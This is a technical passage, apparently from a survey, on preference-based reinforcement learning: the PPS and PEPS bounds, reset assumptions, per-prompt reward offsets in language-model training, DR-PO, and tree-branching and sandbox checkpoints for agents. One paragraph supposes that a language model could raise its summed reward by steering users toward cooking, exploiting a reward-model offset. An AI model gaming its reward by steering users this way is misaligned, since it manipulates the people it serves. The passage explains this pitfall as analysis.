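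### Working backwards with a simulator

The algorithm for the case with a simulator is called Preference-based Policy Search, or PPS. It starts with the states at the last step of the episode and works back to the first. In each state it runs a contest between the available actions:

1. Reset the simulator to the state, take one action, and then follow the policy already learned for the later steps.
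2. Reset to the same state and do the same with another action.
3. Ask the person which of the two trajectories is better.

PPS repeats these steps until it can identify a winning action, then moves on to the next state. In the corridor, a contest on square 8 with three steps left would compare the trajectory 8-9-10 with 8-7-8-9. PPS has already learned to move right in the later steps, so the two trajectories differ only because of the first move.

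A dueling bandit algorithm, which looks for the best of several options using only noisy comparisons between pairs, decides which actions to compare and when to stop. Errors could add up over H steps, so PPS allows an error of only about ε/H per state. A good dueling bandit algorithm needs roughly A(H/ε)² comparisons per state to reach this accuracy, or about H²SA/ε² across all S states. Each comparison uses two trajectories of at most H steps, so the number of simulator steps is about H³SA/ε².

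### Arriving twice without a simulator

Without a simulator, the program can't place the agent in the state that a query is about. Preference-based Exploration and Policy Search (PEPS) has the agent learn to get there instead. It also works backwards through the states, and for each one it creates an artificial reward of 1 for reaching that state and 0 for everything else. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm then trains the agent on this reward, with no human input.

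Every episode begins at s₀. The first time the agent reaches the target state, it takes one of the two actions being compared and follows the learned policy to the end of the episode. The next time it reaches that state, it takes the other action. The person compares the two continuations, and the dueling bandit algorithm chooses the next pair of actions.

PEPS therefore uses separate episodes to recreate PPS's comparisons between trajectories that start in the same state. It needs a reset after each episode, but not resets to arbitrary states. It also needs a finite number of states, so that the agent can reach exactly the same state twice. A physical robot would only get close to an earlier state, as with GEAR's return trips.

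The analysis ignores states that every policy reaches with probability below ε/(2S). Because no value exceeds 1, mistakes in all of these states together can reduce a policy's value by at most ε/2.

### What the bounds say

Suppose a task has 20 states, 5 steps per episode and 2 actions, and the final policy should be within 0.1 of the best. The table leaves out constants and logarithms. The second version of PEPS runs for a fixed number of episodes per state instead of stopping at a fixed accuracy.

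| Algorithm | Comparisons | Steps, leading term | Steps, second term |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPS, with a simulator | H²SA/ε² = 100,000 | H³SA/ε² = 500,000 | None |
| PEPS, fixed accuracy | H²SA/ε² = 100,000 | H³S²A/ε³ = 100 million | S⁴AH³/ε = 400 million |
| PEPS, fixed number of episodes | HS²A/ε² = 400,000 | H²S²A/ε² = 2 million | S⁴AH³/ε = 400 million |

The first two rows have the same bound on comparisons, so the person doesn't have to answer more questions without a simulator. Only the agent's steps increase, and their leading term grows by a factor of S/ε, which is 200 here.

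This factor comes from the hardest-to-reach states among those the analysis includes. In this example, the agent may reach such a state only once in 400 episodes. A single comparison would then take about 800 episodes, or 4,000 steps, compared with at most 10 steps with a simulator. The second term in the table is the experience needed to learn how to reach each state.

These are upper bounds, so the amount of experience they give is enough, up to the missing constants and logarithms, but an algorithm may need much less. The logarithms can be large. With δ = 0.05, they would multiply the second term by about 1,200.

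Xu and colleagues also give lower bounds, which no algorithm can beat in the worst case. For this example, the bounds are 4,000 comparisons and 20,000 steps, again ignoring constants and logarithms. Learning without a simulator could therefore require far fewer steps than the 500 million in the table.

Results from ordinary reinforcement learning also suggest that part of the gap may come from the design of PEPS. For an agent that sees its rewards but has no simulator, the best upper bound that Xu and colleagues cite is H³SA/ε², or 500,000 steps, which matches the leading term for PPS. Such an agent learns something useful in every state it passes through, while PEPS concentrates on one target state at a time.

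Even the smaller number of comparisons is a lot for a person to answer. At the three to five seconds per answer that Christiano and colleagues measured, 100,000 comparisons would take between 83 and 139 hours. Their robot tasks used 700 comparisons each, but had no guarantee.

### Trading answers for steps

The two versions of PEPS differ in how many comparisons they ask of the person and how many episodes they need from the agent. One version compares actions to the same accuracy in every state, which takes a very large number of episodes because some states are rarely visited. The other fixes the number of episodes per state, so it collects many comparisons in states that are easy to reach and few in the others. A mistake in a rarely visited state lowers the average reward only slightly, so the final policy can still be within ε of the best.

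The second version reduces the leading term in the number of steps by a factor of H/ε, which is 50 in the example, but needs S/H = 4 times as many comparisons. At ε = 0.1 this is a poor trade, because the second term stays at 400 million steps and the total falls only from 500 million to 402 million. At ε = 0.01, however, the total falls from 104 billion steps to 4.2 billion, while comparisons rise from 10 million to 40 million. The second version also needs an extra assumption about how preferences between three policies relate.

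### Small experiments

Xu and colleagues tested PEPS in two simulated environments. In the first, the agent crosses a four-by-four grid by moving right or down and can collect rewards on the way. The second is a randomly generated task with 20 states and 5 steps, the same size as the example above. A program answered the queries using the Bradley-Terry model, making almost no mistakes in one setting and many in the other.

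The budget was between 2 and 8 episodes for each state, so the agent had at most 160 episodes, or 800 steps, in the random task. Even so, PEPS did better than two earlier methods in both environments, by more than two standard deviations in the random task. In the grid, PEPS nearly always found the best policy when the answers contained almost no mistakes. The results varied much more with noisy answers, and in a further test with extremely noisy answers, PEPS was no better than the other methods in the grid.

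Xu and colleagues set no target for ε in their experiments, so the results don't show that 800 steps are enough for the accuracy in the table. They also didn't run PPS, so the results don't measure the value of a simulator. The two competing methods were designed to perform well during learning, rather than to find the best policy at the end.

The program in the experiments was also a variant of PEPS. It used a simpler learning algorithm and ran a contest in whatever state the agent had reached, instead of waiting for the target state. As printed, the pseudocode for this variant doesn't check that the two trajectories in a comparison began in the same state. If the program followed it literally, some queries compared trajectories that began in different states.

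### Guarantees for whole episodes

PEPS learns which action wins in each state, so it has to bring the agent back to that state. Other methods learn a score for trajectories and can use any comparison to improve it. They mostly come with a bound on the total shortfall during learning, which theorists call regret. (This is a different quantity from the regret of a clip.)

*Dueling Posterior Sampling for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Novoseller, Wei and colleagues, 2019) gave the first such guarantee. Its algorithm keeps a probability distribution over possible rewards and transition probabilities. In each round, it samples two sets of rewards and transition probabilities from this distribution and computes the best policy for each set. The agent runs each policy for one episode, and the person compares the two trajectories.

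The algorithm describes each trajectory by how many times it visited each combination of state and action, then uses linear regression to work out which visits explain the person's answers. The two episodes being compared may begin in different states, and the visit counts reflect that difference.

Novoseller and colleagues prove that the average shortfall of Dueling Posterior Sampling eventually approaches zero, assuming that the probability of preferring a trajectory rises linearly with its advantage over the other. The proof doesn't usefully bound the number of episodes this takes, and Xu and colleagues point out that the estimates it relies on might take time exponential in H to converge. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, PEPS outperformed Dueling Posterior Sampling and one other method.

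In *Dueling RL*, Pacchiano, Saha and Lee (2021) give bounds for a finite number of rounds. They assume that the person's answers follow the Bradley-Terry model and that a trajectory's score is a weighted sum of d known features. A feature can describe the whole trajectory, so the score need not be a sum of per-step rewards, and the best action may depend on everything that has happened in the episode.

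In each round, the algorithm keeps only the policies that could still be the best given the comparisons so far. From these, it picks the two whose expected features differ most in directions where the reward weights are uncertain. The agent runs both from the usual starting states, and the person compares the two trajectories.

If the learner knows the transition probabilities, the total shortfall over T rounds grows roughly with d√T. Such a learner can calculate what any policy would do on average, although the person still judges trajectories from real episodes. If it has to learn the transitions as well, the bound is

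κd√T + H^(3/2) √(SAdHT) + HS √(AdHT),

without constants and logarithms. The number κ plays the same role as in the earlier guarantee for D-optimal design and is at least 4.

In the example with 20 states, suppose each combination of state and action has its own feature, so that d is 40, and κ has its lowest value of 4. The three terms are then 160√T, 1,000√T and 2,000√T. The first comes from learning what the person prefers. The other two come from learning how the environment works, which accounts for most of the bound, as it does with PEPS. In this algorithm, the person answers a query after every pair of episodes, so exploring the environment also takes up human time. PEPS avoids this by exploring without asking anything. The method of Schlaginhaufen and colleagues avoids much of it by selecting queries from a larger collection of trajectories.

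Schlaginhaufen and colleagues compare their bounds with earlier ones. All of these bounds grow with √T, so halving the average shortfall takes four times as many rounds.

Recent work relaxes other assumptions but still assumes that learning happens in episodes. *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (2026) allows answers from several sources that deviate from the true preferences by a limited total amount. It compares each new trajectory with one from a fixed reference policy, such as a controller that engineers have already approved. *Learning Kernel-Based MDPs from Episodic Preferential Feedback* (2026) bounds the shortfall for environments modelled with kernels, which can represent nonlinear functions.

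### Comparing two options on the spot

Sometimes the agent can offer two options in the same state without returning to it. Tsuchiya, Ito and Luo (2025), in *From Dueling Bandits to Episodic MDPs*, give the example of a website that shows a user two recommendations and records which one they choose. The pair shown also affects what the user does next. The theory treats showing a pair as a single action, so the agent gets a same-start comparison in every state it visits.

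The person's preferences may change from one episode to the next and may form cycles like the one between A, B and C. Tsuchiya and colleagues therefore score each option by its chance of beating a randomly chosen one in the same state. Their algorithm estimates this score by showing the person a random pair of options with a fixed probability in every state it visits. Poor choices in rare states have little effect on the total, so the algorithm doesn't need to steer towards those states as PEPS does.

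With S states, K options per state, H steps per episode and known transitions, the lowest possible total shortfall over T episodes is about (H³SK)^(1/3) T^(2/3) when T is large. If the chosen pair of options had no effect on the next state, H² would replace H³. With 20 states, 2 options, 5 steps and a million episodes, the first expression gives about 171,000 and the second about 100,000. The first is larger because the pairs that reveal the most about a person's preferences may also lead to worse states. Learning the transitions adds only terms that grow more slowly with T.

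This kind of comparison needs little extra agent experience because it leaves out most of what a person compares in PEPS, which is where each action leads by the end of the episode. The user judges only the two options on the screen. The agent also still returns to its usual starting state after each episode.

### Learning from recordings

A program that works only from recordings can't use any kind of reset, because it never acts in the environment during learning. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) studies this case for both numerical scores and preferences between whole trajectories. When the learner compares a policy π with the behaviour in the recordings, errors in the learned reward can distort the result by at most

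√( H · C(π) · Var(error) ).

The error is the difference between a trajectory's predicted and true total reward, and Var is its variance across the recordings. Comparisons can't reveal an error that is the same for every trajectory, but such an error has zero variance and does no harm. C(π) reflects how well the recordings cover the states and actions that π would use. As with Sim-OPRL, more answers can't make up for poor coverage, whereas an agent with episodic resets could collect the missing experience.

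*Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback* (2025) studies a learner that starts with a set of recorded comparisons and then runs further episodes to improve on them. The paper bounds the expected shortfall of the final policy, which doesn't include poor performance during learning.

### A single life without restarts

All of these guarantees assume either that the agent restarts regularly or that somebody has already recorded its experience. A cleaning robot learning in someone's home has neither advantage. Theory for this situation is difficult even when the agent sees its rewards. *Optimal Variance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Infinite-Horizon MDPs* (2026) describes learning without a built-in reset as much less well understood than learning in episodes.

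The classical measure in such tasks compares the agent's rewards with the best long-run average. To guarantee that the average shortfall keeps shrinking, theorists must assume something about the environment, such as that the agent can get from any state to any other. This assumption fails for a robot that can push an object permanently out of reach. After that mistake, the robot may fall short of the best average forever, however well it learns.

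Another measure avoids the assumption by judging the agent against what is still possible from the states it visits. It therefore does not penalise the robot at every later step for losing the object. A low total means that the agent learned to act well in its situation, even if its own actions led to that situation. People who judge a clip by regret make a similar allowance for a bad starting position.

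The closest result for preferences is in *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems*, by Colaço Carr, Panangaden and colleagues (2026). They note that earlier theoretical models of learning from pairwise preferences all end after a known number of steps. Their own model, the Markov decision contest, can continue forever. A number M measures how strongly a person prefers one combination of state and action to another. To compare two policies, they average M over all pairs of combinations, one from each policy, weighted by the share of time each policy spends on its combination in the long run. A policy is optimal if this average is not negative against any other policy.

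The preferences may form a cycle. In one test with a simulated walker, high posture beats speed, speed beats stability, and stability beats high posture. The optimal policy spends a third of its time on each. Colaço Carr and colleagues prove that an optimal policy need depend only on the current state, not the whole history, and that a computer can find one in time polynomial in the number of states and actions.

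The proofs assume that each fixed, deterministic policy eventually settles into one set of states wherever it starts, so the starting state doesn't affect long-run comparisons. This assumption rules out many tasks with irreversible outcomes. The corridor violates it if the agent stays at the exit once it gets there, because an agent that always moves left ends up on square 0 if it starts inside but remains at the exit if it starts there.

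Colaço Carr and colleagues also give an algorithm that improves a policy in rounds. After K rounds, the policy's distance from the optimum is at most proportional to 1/√K. But each round uses the current policy's exact long-run shares and action values, which a real agent would have to estimate from experience. The bound therefore limits the number of rounds, but not the number of environment steps or human answers.

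In the experiments, the program estimated these quantities from simulated robot runs of up to 2,048 steps, some of which ended early. Two versions of the algorithm generally learned faster than an earlier method that averages its preference signal over a whole trajectory. Averaging over longer stretches gave worse results in most environments. These tests support using short comparisons in long tasks, but they don't show how an agent would learn without restarts.

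The result therefore covers a goal that extends over an endless life, but not learning within one. Pacchiano and colleagues likewise leave endless tasks to future work, and none of the other guarantees described here for learning from preferences covers them. An agent that could get from any state to any other could still compare trajectories from the same start, as PEPS does, by returning to a state it had visited before. The amount of experience needed would then depend on how long it takes to travel between states, which none of these bounds includes.

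## Does preference training of language models rely on resets?

Developers who train a language model on human preferences usually show a person two replies to the same prompt and ask which is better. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on the method, describes how developers use such pairs of chosen and rejected replies to train a reward model. Each pair is a same-start comparison. What the model writes next depends only on the text it receives, so feeding in the same prompt again resets it to the same state. Most preference training of language models therefore returned to the same-start setting that Christiano and colleagues had left, but kept their kind of reward model.

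Language models are very easy to reset. Chang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) point out in *Dataset Reset Policy Optimization for RLHF* that the transitions are known and deterministic. The next state is the current text plus the token (a word or part of a word) that the model has just chosen. A program can therefore start the model from any prompt or half-finished reply. This allows arbitrary resets, but standard training starts replies only at the end of a prompt.

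### Prompts as states and replies as actions

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) formalize this setting in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*. Their example is InstructGPT, an OpenAI model trained to follow instructions. A program draws prompts from an existing collection, language models write several replies to each, and a person ranks the replies.

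Zhu and colleagues treat the prompt as the state s and the whole reply as a single action a. This makes the task a contextual bandit, a reinforcement learning problem with one step per episode. The reward is a weighted sum of known features, r(s, a) = θ·φ(s, a). They model a person's choice between two replies with the Bradley-Terry model. When there are more than two, the person ranks them by picking a favourite with probability proportional to exp(r), then a favourite among the rest, and so on.

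In this setting, it doesn't matter whether people judge replies by partial return, return plus end value, or regret. Return plus end value and regret always give the same preference when the replies share a start. Because the episode ends with the reply, there is no end value, so partial return gives that preference too.

Zhu and colleagues still compare trajectories that start from the same state when they extend their theory to many steps. But they say in a footnote that their results also hold for comparisons between replies to different prompts. Using the same prompt is therefore a convention, though it limits what can be learned from the comparisons.

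### An offset for every prompt

Suppose a reward model r(x, y) scores a reply y to a prompt x. Adding an amount c(x) that depends only on the prompt changes both scores in a pair equally, so every predicted preference stays the same. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, states this as a proposition. In the example below, model B subtracts 4 from the scores of both replies to the first prompt and leaves the scores for the second prompt unchanged.

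| Prompt | Reply | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the capital of Australia? | Canberra | 3 | −1 |
| What is the capital of Australia? | Sydney | 0 | −4 |
| Write a limerick about rain | A funny limerick | 2 | 2 |
| Write a limerick about rain | A clumsy limerick | 1 | 1 |

Both models predict that a person picks Canberra over Sydney with probability 0.95 and the funny limerick over the clumsy one with probability 0.73. More comparisons of the same kind can't distinguish the models, but a comparison between prompts could, because model A predicts that "Canberra" beats the clumsy limerick with probability 0.88 and model B predicts 0.12.

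Zhu and colleagues give a small example of the same gap in terms of features. Two replies to one prompt have the features (1, 1) and (1, 0). Their difference is (0, 1), so the data contain no information about the weight of the first feature. Anything that all replies to a prompt share, such as its topic, cancels out. A neural network still assigns every prompt some offset, but that offset comes from the network's starting weights and the way it generalises, not from anything people have said about that prompt.

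### Where the offset cancels and where it matters

The offset is harmless when a policy π learns to give the best reply to each prompt. Its expected reward on prompt x is

Σ π(y | x) [r(x, y) + c(x)] = Σ π(y | x) r(x, y) + c(x),

because the probabilities of all possible replies add up to 1. Every policy gains the same amount, and no reply can change which prompt the model has already received.

Developers usually also penalise the model for diverging from a reference model. With a penalty of strength λ, the best policy gives each reply a probability proportional to π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/λ). The offset multiplies all these weights by exp(c(x)/λ), which cancels when the weights are normalised. If λ = 1 and the reference model outputs "Canberra" and "Sydney" equally often, the trained model outputs "Canberra" 95% of the time under either reward model.

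A common algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), removes the offset explicitly by sampling several replies to one prompt and subtracting their average score from each reply's score. The two replies about Australia then get 1.5 and −1.5 under both models.

The offset does matter when a program compares scores across prompts. Suppose a developer wants to keep the best two of the four replies as training examples. Using model A, the developer would keep "Canberra" and the funny limerick, but using model B, they would keep both limericks and lose the correct answer. Fixed thresholds have the same problem. A product that shows only replies scoring above 0 would block "Canberra" and show the clumsy limerick if it used model B. Subtracting each prompt's average score would remove the offset, but a prompt with only bad replies would then look the same as one with only good replies.

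Training can also go wrong if replies affect later prompts. In a conversation, the prompt for the next reply includes everything written before it. Suppose a program adds up the scores of all replies in a conversation, and the reward model happens to have a high offset for conversations about cooking. The language model can then raise its total score by steering users towards cooking. The bonus on square 3 of the corridor caused the same problem.

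### Comparing replies to different prompts

Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, ask whether annotators should compare replies to different prompts. Each reply typically appears in only one comparison, so N replies give N/2 comparisons, but estimating N separate scores from random pairs takes at least on the order of N log N. A reward model can work with so few comparisons only because it predicts scores from features of the text, and the theory for such a model does not require the two replies to share a prompt.

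Sun and colleagues argue for mixing prompts because it makes the better reply easier to recognise. They assume that an annotator labels a pair correctly with probability 1/(1 + exp(−β|Δr|)), where Δr is the true difference in score and β is the annotator's skill. If β is 1 and the scores of replies to one prompt are normally distributed with a variance of 1, the annotator labels 67.5% of pairs correctly. If the average score also varies from prompt to prompt with a variance of 1, two replies to random prompts differ more in score, and accuracy rises to 72.5%. They prove that mixing prompts never lowers average accuracy for a broad class of score distributions.

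However, even a correct label teaches the reward model little about which replies to prefer if a reply won only because its prompt was easier to answer well. The experiments tested whether the gain in accuracy outweighs this drawback. They used three open language models with 2 to 8 billion parameters and a fine-tuned version of each, two public sets of prompts about helpfulness and harmlessness, and 40,000 comparisons per run. Existing reward models, rather than human annotators, labeled the comparisons. For each new prompt, the newly trained reward model picked the best of 500 replies, and the model that had labeled the comparisons scored that reply.

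Reward models trained on mixed prompts chose better replies. To find out why, Sun and colleagues generated ten replies per prompt and built pairs in two ways:

- When they paired the two middle-ranked replies, same-prompt comparisons often failed to produce a useful reward model, and mixing prompts helped a lot.
- When they paired the best reply with the worst, mixing prompts made much less difference, though it did no clear harm.

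The score gap between two randomly chosen replies to a prompt was about as small as the gap between the middle pair, so ordinary preference data may have the same weakness.

The test compared replies only within each prompt, where offsets cancel. It therefore shows that mixing prompts improved the ranking of replies to a single prompt, but not that the reward models learned the right offsets. The simulated annotators also made the task easier than it would be for people, because a program that scores every reply can compare any two, even the name of a capital city and a limerick. And if the annotating models were trained on same-prompt pairs, their score differences between prompts would also include arbitrary offsets.

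People might instead judge how well each reply answers its own prompt, which corresponds to judging clips by regret. If "Canberra" and the funny limerick are the best possible replies to their prompts, a person who judges this way has no preference between them, but model A predicts they will pick "Canberra" with probability 0.73. Comparisons across prompts would still not reveal model A's offsets.

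Sun and colleagues also tried training an ordinary classifier to separate winning replies from losing ones, ignoring how they were paired. It generally did better than the Bradley-Terry model, except when fewer than about 10% of the labels were wrong. With same-prompt data, every prompt supplies one winner and one loser, which encourages the classifier to centre each prompt's scores around zero. This fixes each prompt's offset by treating all prompts as equal, so the classifier doesn't learn how they differ.

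### Restarting in the middle of a reply

Chang and colleagues make fuller use of resets. Their method, Dataset Reset Policy Optimization (DR-PO), begins with a fine-tuned language model and a reward model trained on human comparisons. It then repeats the following steps:

1. Pick a recorded reply at random and cut it off at a random point.
2. Let the current policy write the rest.
3. Score the result with the reward model, and subtract a penalty for straying from the fine-tuned model.
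4. Update the policy with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The experiments used PPO, which limits how far each update can move the policy.

The main test was summarising Reddit posts in at most 53 tokens, using a model with 2.8 billion parameters. GPT-4 compared the model's summaries of 600 posts with summaries written by people.

| Training method | Share of summaries that GPT-4 preferred to the human one |
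|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on human summaries only | 31.6% |
| Direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on the comparisons without a separate reward model | 52.6% |
| PPO, always starting from the prompt | 62.3% |
| DR-PO | 70.2% |

The DR-PO model diverged only slightly more from the fine-tuned model than the PPO model did. When Chang and colleagues varied the share of replies that started from a reset, the win rate was 60.7% with no resets, 66.5% with half, 64.3% with three quarters and 68.5% with all. They did only one run per setting. On news articles it had not trained on, the DR-PO model won 12.0% of comparisons, while the PPO model won 8.5%.

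The restarts began partway through summaries that people had written. PPO never trained from these openings, so the comparison doesn't separate the benefit of starting partway through from the benefit of starting with good text. Restarting from the model's own half-finished summaries would help separate the two.

DR-PO uses resets only to train the policy. The people whose choices trained the reward model compared complete summaries and never saw two endings to the same opening. Wilson and colleagues, by contrast, used resets to build the queries.

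For robots and other systems that can't be reset this way, Chang and colleagues suggest running the initial policy up to some point and then switching to the policy being trained. This needs only episodic resets, but the system has to go through the opening steps every time.

### When the model acts through tools

A language model that searches the web, runs programs or clicks through an app is usually called an agent. Its state includes the text it has read and written and everything its tools can change. Feeding the text back to the model restores that part of the state, but may not undo changes its tools have made.

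That is enough for some tools, such as a search engine. *Tree Search for LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ji, Ma and colleagues, 2025) trains agents to answer questions with one. Its method, Tree-GRPO, records a few complete runs, picks random steps in them, feeds the model the recorded text up to each step, and has it generate a new continuation. An average branch takes half the resources of a full run, so the resources for four full runs can instead produce two full runs and four branches, which gives six runs. An automatic check of the final answer supplies the reward, and the method compares runs within each tree (a full run and its branches) and across trees.

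Comparing two endings from the same step is close to preference learning. Ji and colleagues show that if every ending either succeeds or fails, the comparison pushes the policy in the same direction as DPO would on that pair, but with a different weight. In their method, Tree-GRPO, the weight is p(1 − p), where p is the chance of success from that step, so a step with even odds gets a weight of 0.25 and a step that succeeds 90% of the time gets 0.09. With one small model, Tree-GRPO outperformed training on separate runs while using a quarter of the budget. The method assumes that the recorded text contains everything relevant to what happens next, which is reasonable when searching doesn't change the environment.

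Other methods use the same kind of fork. *PORTool* (2025) compares steps that follow the same history of tool calls. In *Discovery and Reinforcement of Tool-Integrated Reasoning Chains via Rollout Trees* (2026), an agent did better when training compared branches from the same fork than when it gave every step of a run equal credit. *Why Tree-Style Branching Matters for Thought Advantage Estimation in GRPO* (2025) describes methods that branch at uncertain tokens, between steps of reasoning, or where the model finishes thinking and starts its answer.

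### Copying the agent's surroundings

An agent that edits files or runs programs needs a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that a program can save and restore. *DeltaBox* (2026) describes how training systems save one prepared sandbox and restore it for each run. The sandbox's state includes files and the memory of running programs. A file-system snapshot can take as little as 10 milliseconds to restore, but it omits the memory.

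Copying only part of an agent's environment can corrupt a comparison between two runs. *Agentic Data Environments* (2026) considers an agent that works on a database through a Python program. If only the database branches, the program may keep using outdated values from its memory. If only the program branches, one run's changes to the database affect the other. The two runs no longer start from the same state, even though their text is identical. *Planarian* (2026) extends saving and restoring to remote services that an agent has changed, including those without a save function of their own.

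In *Where to Learn and How Far to Roll Out*, Chai, Kong and colleagues (2026) apply such checkpoints to agents that operate phone and computer apps. Stronger models first complete the tasks, and the program saves a checkpoint at each step. In the phone environment, restoring a checkpoint took 2.97 seconds, while repeating ten actions to reach the same state took 15.7 seconds. Repeating actions is also unreliable, because a page may load more slowly the second time or an animation may still be running.

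The program trains mainly from states where the agent is unsure. It samples eight actions in a state and computes the probability that two of them, picked at random, differ. If five samples agree on one action and three on another, the probability is 0.54, which exceeds the threshold of 0.45. With a six-to-two split it is 0.43, and the program skips the state. Training starts with single steps, moves on to finishing the task from a late checkpoint, and then works back towards the beginning. This took 56% to 61% fewer steps in the environment than always starting from the beginning, and the agent performed better. The method requires apps that allow checkpoints and another model that can already do the tasks.

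### Live services and unmatched runs

Restoring an agent to a checkpoint does not undo an email it has already sent to a supplier, and a live website may change its prices between two runs. A person can instead compare two draft emails before the agent sends either. This is a same-start comparison without a reset, much like the operator's corrections in the robot experiments of Mo and colleagues, but the person can't see how the supplier would have answered.

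The other option is to learn from runs that share little or nothing after the start. TriGRPO, the method in *Hindsight Credit Assignment over Trees for Agentic RL* (2026), does this in part. It branches runs from shared openings, but also keeps baselines from past runs on the same task and on the same type of task. If all the current runs fail, comparing them with one another gives no signal, but the baselines still show they did worse than usual. Using one baseline for a type of task assumes its tasks are about equally hard. If they aren't, a run on a hard task looks worse than it was, which adds noise to the training signal.

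Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, give a guarantee for learning without any branching. Their agent sees only a total reward for each run, or a preference between two runs, and always starts from the task's usual starting states. To explore, it follows its current policy for some number of steps and a fixed policy after that. With total rewards, the number of runs it needs grows with

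C_cov H³ / ε²,

where H is the number of steps, ε is the allowed shortfall and C_cov is the coverability of the task. Coverability is low if a single mixture of states and actions includes, at a reasonable rate, whatever any candidate policy would do. Chen and colleagues prove a similar guarantee for preferences.

Long texts can make C_cov very large. For an agent that makes ten yes-or-no decisions, C_cov is 1,024 if every history counts as a separate state and every policy is a candidate. Each further decision doubles it. The guarantee also assumes that every run draws its starting state from the same distribution. An agent that books the last seat on a flight breaks this assumption, because the next run starts with the flight full.
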